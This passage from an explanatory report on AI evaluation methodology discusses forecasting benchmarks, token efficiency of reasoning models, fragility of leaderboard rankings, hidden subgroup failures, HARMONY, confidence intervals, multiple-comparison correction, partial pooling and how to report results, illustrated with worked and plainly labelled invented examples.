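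The benchmark by Obermeier and colleagues gives much broader evidence on accuracy than the data from one home. The median normalised error over its energy datasets was 0.472 for zero-shot Chronos-2 and 0.474 for TiRex-2, against 0.611 for XGBoost and 0.696 for random forests, both of which had trained on each dataset's full history.

Soni and colleagues found the opposite on seven series from electricity transformers, where XGBoost had a MASE of 0.573 and the best foundation model had 1.046. But XGBoost used values from a week earlier, while TimesFM-2.5 apparently received only four days of input. XGBoost also used the value from one hour earlier. If the test supplied the true value every hour, XGBoost was forecasting only one hour ahead, which is easier than forecasting 24 hours ahead.

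The argument from cost is therefore weaker than in 2025, since several strong forecasters now run on a cheap computer. A dedicated network can still be thousands of times smaller and may do better on a particular dataset. We do not yet know whether small networks generally match fine-tuned versions of the current models, because Obermeier and colleagues compared them only with tree methods.

### Generated tokens in language models

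A language model's cost per answer depends heavily on how much it writes. Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Decomposing the Reasoning Efficiency of LLMs*, measure efficiency as the number of correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens:

$$E_0=1000\times\frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{generated tokens}}=1000\times\frac{r_{\text{complete}}\times r_{\text{correct}}}{\bar T} .$$

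Here $r_{\text{complete}}$ is the share of answers that the model finishes within the token limit, $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of finished answers that are right, and $\bar T$ is the average number of tokens per problem. Two models from 2025 show why it is useful to separate these quantities. They were tested on CogniLoad, a set of puzzles about people whose clothes, location and other attributes keep changing.

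| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76% | 75% |
| Answers finished | 98% | 77% |
| Finished answers that are right | 78% | 97% |
| Average tokens | 6,232 | 14,416 |
| Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | 0.123 | 0.052 |

Gemini and o4-mini are almost equally accurate, but o4-mini is about 2.4 times as efficient. Gemini is nearly always right when it finishes, so it might benefit from shorter reasoning or a higher limit (32,768 tokens, including the puzzle). Most of o4-mini's errors are on puzzles it finished but answered incorrectly.

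Kaiser and colleagues also ranked 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on CogniLoad and three other reasoning benchmarks. The rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks ranged from 0.424 to 0.881 for efficiency (median 0.644) and from 0.288 to 0.777 for accuracy (median 0.343). Efficiency rankings therefore seem to carry over between benchmarks better than accuracy rankings do. This is uncertain with only 14 models, and for two of the six pairs the interval for the efficiency correlation includes zero.

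Token counts can't replace measurements of time or money. On the CogniLoad puzzles, GLM-Z1-32B used five times as many processor hours as Qwen3-32B, although the two models are the same size and GLM generated slightly fewer tokens. The difference probably comes from how the servers ran the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated 2.3 times as many tokens as o4-mini but cost 13 times as much.

### The bias from counting only solved tasks

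Some evaluations average the cost only over the tasks a model solved. This leaves out the tokens it spent on failures, which the user pays for as well. If a model solves a share $p$ of the tasks, the full cost of a correct answer is

$$\frac{\bar T}{p}=\bar T_{\text{solved}}+\frac{1-p}{p}\,\bar T_{\text{failed}} .$$

The solved-only average is only the first term. The term it omits is largest for weak models, because $(1-p)/p$ rises from about 0.1 at 92 per cent accuracy to almost 16 at 6 per cent. The last column below is calculated from the efficiencies that Kaiser and colleagues report for CogniLoad.

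| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens, solved tasks only | All tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 6% | 2,045 | 33,400 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 4,303 | 18,900 |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 6,370 | 7,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19% | 10,362 | 79,400 |

Averaged over solved problems only, MiMo uses the fewest tokens of the 25 models tested on CogniLoad, a third as many as GPT-5. When all tokens are counted, MiMo uses more than four times as many per correct answer.

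Wrong answers also tend to be longer than right ones. Among answers that did not hit the token limit, they were 1.23 times as long on average, and 1.86 times as long for GPT-5. A weak model may also solve mainly easy tasks, so an average over only its solved tasks can reflect easier work than a strong model's average. An evaluator should divide the total tokens from all tasks, including unfinished ones, by the number of correct answers. To compare how concisely two models reason, the evaluator can separately average each model's tokens over the tasks that both solved.

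## Drawing a conclusion that the results support

After measuring accuracy, calibration and cost under many conditions, researchers have to turn the results into a claim. They often claim that their model is "state of the art". *Position* (Oh, 2026) found this phrase in the abstracts of 20 to 41 per cent of papers at six major AI conferences in 2025, depending on the conference. The evidence for the claim is usually a better average. Readers may also expect the improvement to be large, the model to win on most datasets, and its lead to survive small changes to the benchmark. Oh checked these three expectations using existing results from public leaderboards.

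### Three tests of a ranking

Suppose model A has a lower average error than model B on $k$ datasets, and let $\delta_i$ be B's error minus A's on dataset $i$. The effect size $d$ is the mean of the $\delta_i$ divided by their standard deviation. The win rate (WR) is the share of datasets on which A has the lower error. The breakdown point (BP) is the smallest share of datasets whose removal would eliminate A's lead.

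$$d=\frac{\bar\delta}{s_\delta},\qquad \text{WR}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf 1\{\delta_i>0\},\qquad \text{BP}=\frac1k\min\Bigl\{|S|:\sum_{i\notin S}\delta_i\le 0\Bigr\}$$

To find the breakdown point, the evaluator removes the datasets on which A does best, one at a time, until B catches up. Oh calls a comparison fragile if the effect size is at most 0.2, the win rate at most 0.6 or the breakdown point at most 0.2.

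If A's advantages over B on ten datasets are 0.30, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, −0.01, −0.02, −0.02, −0.03 and −0.04, the average advantage is 0.028 and the standard deviation is 0.099. The effect size is therefore 0.28, which passes. The win rate fails because A wins on only five datasets, a rate of 0.5. The breakdown point also fails, at 0.1, because removing the first dataset alone puts B ahead on average.

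The effect size passes here even though A's whole lead comes from one dataset. If two models differ on only one of $k$ datasets, the effect size is $1/\sqrt k$, however large the difference. This is above 0.2 when $k < 25$, so the test can't detect the problem on small benchmarks.

Oh applied the tests to ten leaderboards, comparing every pair among the top 20 models on each (14 models for TSFM-Bench, a benchmark of forecasting models). The table gives the percentage of pairs that fail.

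| Leaderboard | Datasets or tasks | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 23.2 | 33.7 | 35.3 | 39.5 |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 25.8 | 20.5 | 40.5 | 42.1 |
| LiveBench (language) | 21 | 21.6 | 39.5 | 35.8 | 44.2 |
| Open ASR (speech) | 8 | 30.0 | 34.7 | 32.1 | 45.8 |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 21.6 | 34.2 | 47.4 | 53.7 |
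| TabArena (tables), regression | 13 | 3.2 | 46.8 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 43.7 | 41.6 | 51.6 | 59.0 |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 27.9 | 37.9 | 59.0 | 61.1 |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error | 72 | 28.6 | 46.2 | 57.1 | 61.5 |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error | 72 | 55.0 | 60.4 | 74.7 | 74.7 |

Of all 1,702 pairs, about 52 per cent fail at least one test. This agrees with Oh's statement that more than half do, although the share is below half on four of the ten leaderboards. The published tables contradict Oh's further claim that the share stays above 50 per cent on all ten when any one threshold is relaxed. With a win-rate threshold of 0.5, the shares range from 35 to 75 per cent.

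The reassuring figure of 3.2 per cent for TabArena's regression tasks is probably an artefact. The top two models differ by 91 in average error, so Oh seems to have averaged errors in their original units. A single dataset with very large values would then determine almost every comparison. The effect sizes are consistent with this. They average 0.28 and hardly vary between pairs, and if one of 13 datasets accounted for nearly all of the difference between two models, the effect size would be about $1/\sqrt{13}$, which is also 0.28.

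On HELM MMLU, 53 per cent of pairs of models in the top ten are fragile, compared with 20 per cent in the top 60. Models with close scores naturally have less secure rankings, and these are also the models most likely to be called the best. Adding tasks didn't make the rankings more secure. Among the top 20 models, 30 per cent of pairs were fragile with seven of the 57 subjects, and 39 per cent with all 57.

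### Why squared error makes rankings more fragile

The last two rows of the table use the same models and datasets, so the difference between them comes from the error measure. For errors $a$ and $b$,

$$a^2-b^2=(a-b)(a+b) .$$

Squaring therefore multiplies the gap on each dataset by the sum of the two models' errors, so datasets where both models do badly get more weight. The example below has one hard dataset and nine easier ones. For simplicity, all of a model's misses on a given dataset are the same size.

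| | Error on the hard dataset | Error on each of the other nine | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.90 | 0.52 | 0.658 | 0.604 |
| Model B | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.625 |

B is better on nine of the ten datasets and has the lower absolute error, but A has the lower squared error because of the hard dataset. Without that dataset, B leads on both measures.

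TSFM-Bench's 72 units come from 18 datasets, each tested at four forecast lengths. Results for the same dataset tend to be correlated, so a fifth of the units can amount to fewer than four datasets. The rankings therefore depend on even less independent evidence than the breakdown points suggest.

A statistically significant difference can still be fragile. On squared error, 59 of the 91 pairs differ significantly by the Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, and 68 are fragile, so at least 36 are both. In some of these pairs, the model that does better on the Wilcoxon test may even have the worse average.

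### Is failing one test of three enough?

Combining the tests makes comparisons look only a little more fragile than the strictest test does alone, because the tests overlap a lot. On every leaderboard, the share of pairs that fail at least one test is at most 11 percentage points above the share that fail the strictest single test.

The breakdown point is usually the strictest of the three tests. If the differences between two models follow a normal distribution, a win rate of 0.6 corresponds to an effect size of 0.25. Removing the best fifth of the datasets lowers the average of the rest by 0.35 standard deviations, so a breakdown point of 0.2 corresponds to an effect size of 0.35. All three tests then set a minimum effect size, at 0.20, 0.25 and 0.35, so a result that fails either of the other two also fails the breakdown test.

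Oh's overall figure therefore depends mostly on the choice of 0.2 for the breakdown point. That choice is strict in one sense, because the evaluator removes exactly the datasets that favour the leader, and few users will have a workload that excludes all of them. When the breakdown point is low, the lead depends on a small part of the benchmark, but the leader may still be the better model.

Oh rightly acknowledges that the thresholds are a matter of judgement and doesn't propose that a model must pass all three tests to count as progress. An author can report the three values and let readers apply their own thresholds.

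### Large groups on which better models do worse

The three tests need results for separate datasets, but a model can also fail on part of a single dataset. In the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) quotes the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75 per cent of the data in a new setting.

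The research behind the article supports something weaker. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, began with a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which models that do better on the kind of data they were trained on also do better on new kinds. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per task and recorded which test examples each one got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset of the new data on which the correlation between the two accuracies is as low as possible:

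$$\min_{s}\ \text{corr}\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\,\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(s)\bigr)\quad\text{with a fixed number of examples in } s .$$

The table gives the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The shares follow from the published counts.

| New data | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
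| Tissue images from one new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue images from another new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |

The correlation was 0.86 on all the new chest X-rays but −0.60 on the subset of 55,000. The better models therefore tended to do worse on that subset, though the best model did not necessarily come last.

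It also doesn't show how much accuracy the better models lost. Suppose a strong model gets 78 per cent of the subset and 95 per cent of the other X-rays right, while a weak model gets 80 and 70 per cent. The strong model is only two points behind on the subset and still leads overall, 82 to 78 per cent. A hospital would need the actual accuracies to know whether the reversal matters.

A search over thousands of examples will find some unfavourable subset by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues tested each subset on models they had not used to find it. The result also held, though less strongly, when the two sets of models had different architectures. Subsets of the examples misclassified most often had correlations near zero, so difficult or mislabelled images alone don't explain the reversal.

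The search still does not give a hospital a way to recognise the affected patients. Salaudeen and colleagues report that certain chest conditions were only modestly more common in the chest X-ray subset than in the full data. AI-generated descriptions were also too inconsistent to define the subsets.

Zero-shot models that connect images and text didn't show the reversal. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as robustness, because the "familiar" and "new" images may both have been new to these models, or both in their training data. The finding therefore applies to models trained on one set of hospitals or cameras and used on another, and its relevance to zero-shot use is unknown.

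### Measuring whether an average represents its parts

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a single number, HARMONY, for how evenly a model's performance is spread within a benchmark. They first group questions on which the model's predicted probabilities are similar. Group $i$ contains a share $w_i$ of the questions, and the model's accuracy on it is $a_i$. With $\mu$ as the overall accuracy, the steps are

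$$p_i=\frac{w_i\,e^{-((a_i-\mu)/b)^2}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-((a_j-\mu)/b)^2}},\qquad \text{HARMONY}=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i ,$$

where $k$ is the number of groups. A group gets less weight if it is small or if its accuracy is far from the average. HARMONY is 1 when all the weights are equal and close to 0 when one group has nearly all the weight.

The bandwidth $b$ determines what counts as far from the average. Uzunoğlu and colleagues set it to 1.4826 times the median distance of the groups' accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 0.02. Since $b$ grows with the spread of the accuracies, HARMONY can be the same for a narrow spread and a wide one, as these invented examples show.

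| Accuracy in four groups | Share of questions in each group | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| 68%, 69%, 71%, 72% | 25% each | 0.97 |
| 50%, 60%, 80%, 90% | 25% each | 0.97 |
| 70% in all four | 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.42 |

HARMONY is high in the second row, even though the average of 70 per cent isn't close to any group's accuracy. In the last row, every group's accuracy equals the average, but HARMONY is low because one group dominates. Uzunoğlu and colleagues state that the measure combines group size with differences in performance and isn't meant to capture the size of those differences. Readers still need the accuracy in each group to see how far it can be from the average.

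HARMONY varied considerably across 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 language models. Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed questions from overrepresented groups. Average accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially, and often significantly, on the medical benchmark PubMedQA. This is evidence that the mix of questions affects some published scores. But the researchers removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY, so larger changes there are partly a result of the procedure.

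### Intervals for win rates and scores

A benchmark's tasks are also a sample, and a different set of similar tasks would give a different win rate. Shchur and colleagues therefore publish 95 per cent bootstrap intervals for every pairwise win rate and skill score on fev-bench. A bootstrap draws 100 tasks from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the win rate. The interval covers the middle 95 per cent of the values from many such draws.

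If a model wins 55 of 100 independent tasks against another, the 95 per cent interval for its win rate runs from about 45 to 65 per cent, so the other model could easily be as good. With 60 wins, the interval runs from about 50 to 70 per cent. A model therefore needs to win about 60 of the 100 tasks before we can conclude that it wins more often than the other.

*A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* (2026) claims only what these intervals support. Its new model, iAmTime, has the highest overall win rates in its comparison on fev-bench, but the paper describes it as comparable to Chronos-2 and one version of Toto 2.0, and claims consistent advantages only over the other models. Skill scores need the same care. *TabPFN-3.5* reports a skill score 1.1 points higher for its new model than for an earlier version specialised for time series, but only an interval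 for this difference can show whether it is more than noise.

Comparing two separate intervals is not a good substitute. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government bodies that evaluate AI, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95 per cent interval of 74 to 89 per cent. Another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better, since the two intervals overlap.

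That conclusion is sound with 100 questions, but requiring that the intervals not overlap is generally too strict a test. If the models answer 830 and 870 of 1,000 questions correctly, their intervals are 80.5 to 85.2 and 84.8 to 88.9 per cent, which overlap slightly. Yet the interval for the difference is 0.9 to 7.1 points, even if the evaluator treats the two sets of answers as independent. It excludes zero, so the second model is probably better. When both models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question usually narrows the interval further.

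### Noise in small groups

Splitting the results by domain leaves fewer tests in each group and makes it more likely that a striking result will appear by chance. If two models are equally good in 20 independent groups, the probability of at least one "significant" difference at the 5 per cent level is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, argue strongly for detailed breakdowns but give the same warning. They advise evaluators to use large and varied test sets, correct for multiple comparisons and choose the important groups in advance where possible.

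In the following invented example, an evaluator compares a pretrained forecaster with one of the same design trained from scratch. The evaluator calculates the percentage by which pretraining reduces the error on each series, and these reductions have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Bootstrapping the reductions within each domain gives the intervals in the table. This is a paired bootstrap, because each reduction compares the two models on the same series. If the series come in related clusters, the evaluator should resample whole clusters. For TSFM-Bench, this would mean resampling the 18 datasets and keeping each one's four forecast lengths together.

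| Domain | Series | Reduction in error | 95% interval | p-value | Corrected p-value | Partially pooled reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 400 | 3% | 1 to 5 | 0.003 | 0.02 | 2.8% |
| Transport | 400 | 2% | 0 to 4 | 0.046 | 0.10 | 2.0% |
| Retail | 100 | 5% | 1 to 9 | 0.012 | 0.06 | 3.5% |
| Weather | 100 | −1% | −5 to 3 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.5% |
| Health | 25 | 9% | 1 to 17 | 0.024 | 0.10 | 3.4% |
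| Finance | 25 | −9% | −17 to −1 | 0.024 | 0.10 | −0.2% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. Five of the six domains have p-values below 0.05 when considered separately. An evaluator who looked only for striking results might report that pretraining is excellent for health data and harmful for finance, but these two domains have the least evidence.

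The corrected values use Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by that number minus one, and so on. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the method raises it to match. Here the smallest becomes 0.003 × 6 ≈ 0.02 and the next 0.012 × 5 = 0.06. Only the result for energy stays below 0.05, although the reduction for energy is a third of the reduction for health.

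A correction helps to decide which differences to believe, but the evaluator also needs the best estimate of each difference. Partial pooling moves each domain's result towards the overall average, and moves uncertain results further:

$$\hat\theta_g=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_g^2}\,(y_g-\mu) .$$

Here $y_g$ is the measured reduction in domain $g$ and $\sigma_g$ is its standard error, which is 1 point for a domain with 400 series, 2 for one with 100 and 4 for one with 25. The overall average is $\mu$, and $\tau$ measures how much the true reductions vary between domains. If we estimate from earlier benchmarks that $\tau$ is 2 points, weighting each domain by $1/(\tau^2+\sigma_g^2)$ gives $\mu=2$. The estimate for energy then keeps 80 per cent of its distance from the average, but the estimates for health and finance keep only 20 per cent. The estimated reduction for health falls from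 9 to 3.4 per cent.

Government evaluators have developed fuller versions of this method. The UK's AI Security Institute uses hierarchical models for evaluations in which questions are grouped into domains and several AI models answer the same questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a related approach that also estimates each question's difficulty.

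Partial pooling can hide a real failure in a small domain. The estimate of −0.2 per cent for finance depends on the assumption that finance resembles the other domains. If its series behave very differently, the measured −9 per cent may be closer to the truth. Someone who plans to use the model in finance should collect more series. If 400 series still gave −9 per cent, the partially pooled estimate would be −6.8 per cent with the same $\mu$ and $\tau$.

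None of these calculations is valid if the evaluator defines the groups after seeing the results. Suppose the evaluator notices that the pretrained model did badly on eight finance series with sudden jumps and makes "series with jumps" a new group. The bad results are the reason the group exists, so they can't also be evidence that the model fails on jumps. The evaluator can report the pattern as a hypothesis and test it on new series. Writing down the groups, the error measure and the main comparison before the test shows which results were planned.

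### When one number is enough

There is a reasonable case for using averages. A company that forecasts a mixture of products usually wants to run one model, and it can't choose between two models from six separate results. Oh accepts that engineers with deadlines are often right to pick the model with the best average.

But a benchmark's mix of tasks rarely matches a company's workload. In BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, understanding sport counts as much as reasoning about causes, as Burnell and colleagues note. The company should instead choose weights $v_g$ that reflect its own use:

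$$\text{expected reduction}=\sum_g v_g\,\hat\theta_g,\qquad \sum_g v_g=1 .$$

In the example above, weighting by the number of series gives an average reduction of 2.3 per cent, almost entirely because of energy and transport. Based on the partially pooled estimates, a retailer whose forecasts are 60 per cent retail and 40 per cent transport can expect a reduction of 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 2.9 per cent.

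The calculation also shows when there is too little data to decide. If a company forecasts only retail and finance, the measured reductions favour the pretrained model as long as finance makes up less than 36 per cent of the work, while the partially pooled estimates favour it up to 95 per cent. A company with half its work in finance would get opposite answers from the two, so it should test more finance series before choosing.

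Weights work well when small losses in one domain are acceptable in exchange for gains in another, but not when a failure in one domain could cause serious harm. One of the face classifiers in *Gender Shades* was 90 per cent accurate overall, but Burnell and colleagues point out that it misclassified 34.5 per cent of women with darker skin and 0.8 per cent of men with lighter skin. A buyer should first set a maximum error for every group, then use the weighted average only to choose among the models that meet it.

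### Reporting the results

Readers can calculate their own weighted averages only if the evaluator publishes the separate results. Burnell and colleagues recommend that evaluators

- break down performance by the features likely to affect it, and explain how they calculated any average;
- design benchmarks that vary those features systematically;
- publish every system's result on every test case;
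- publish the labels and features of the test cases.

One study found that only 4 per cent of papers at leading AI venues reported full results. Case-by-case results can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. For example, an AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found.

Published scores also often lack basic information about the test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that combines about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The tool places each score on a path with up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a composite, a benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a scoring rule. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" is its accuracy on MATH-500 as part of a composite by the company Artificial Analysis.

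Each entry shows whether someone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether different reports agree. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. For 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

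That last figure is hard to interpret because the threshold ignores sampling error. A gap of that size could arise by chance on a test with 50 questions but is very unlikely to on one with 10,000. In addition, the tool's completeness score measures how much the evaluators disclosed, not how well they designed the test.

The AAIMES Network's minimum list covers the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The network also advises evaluators to withhold part of their test data, since developers may train on anything public. This conflicts with the call by Burnell and colleagues to publish information about every test case. Evaluators can largely reconcile the two by publishing each case's score and group while keeping the question and answer private. Forecasting benchmarks can avoid the conflict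 by using later dates for each new test.

A useful results table for the invented forecasting example could look like this. The exposure labels describe what the pretrained model had seen, and the last column gives the coverage of its 90 per cent intervals.

| Domain | Series | Exposure | Error, pretrained | Error, from scratch | Reduction (95% interval) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
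| Energy | 400 | Related | 0.776 | 0.800 | 3% (1 to 5) | 90% |
| Transport | 400 | Related | 0.882 | 0.900 | 2% (0 to 4) | 89% |
| Retail | 100 | New | 0.855 | 0.900 | 5% (1 to 9) | 88% |
| Weather | 100 | Related | 0.707 | 0.700 | −1% (−5 to 3) | 91% |
| Health | 25 | New | 0.819 | 0.900 | 9% (1 to 17) | 84% |
| Finance | 25 | Unknown | 1.090 | 1.000 | −9% (−17 to −1) | 68% |

A note below the table should give the error measure, context length, horizon, hardware, cost per forecast and number of training seeds. It should also identify which comparisons the evaluator planned. Results on corrupted input should have their own rows, with the error on clean input beside them.

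The claim's wording should then match the table. Oh suggests using phrases such as "ranks first on this benchmark" instead of "state of the art", and reporting the win rate and effect size with them. The claims below become more accurate when they name the models, the data and the quantity measured. The first comes from the invented example, the second from the TS-Fault study of damaged input, and the third from the MIT News article.

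| Too broad | Fits the evidence |
|---|---|
| Pretraining improves forecasts. | Pretraining reduced error by 3 per cent on 400 energy series (95% interval 1 to 5). After correction for six comparisons, the results in the other five domains were inconclusive. |
| Foundation models are the most fragile forecasters. | Across four kinds of deliberately placed fault, zero-shot Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM had the largest average increases in squared error of 21 models. Under shocks, their typical percentage increases were smaller than PatchTST's. |
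| The best model on average can be the worst for up to 75 per cent of new patients. | On a selected 77 per cent of chest X-rays from a new hospital system, models that were more accurate on data from the original hospitals tended to be less accurate. |
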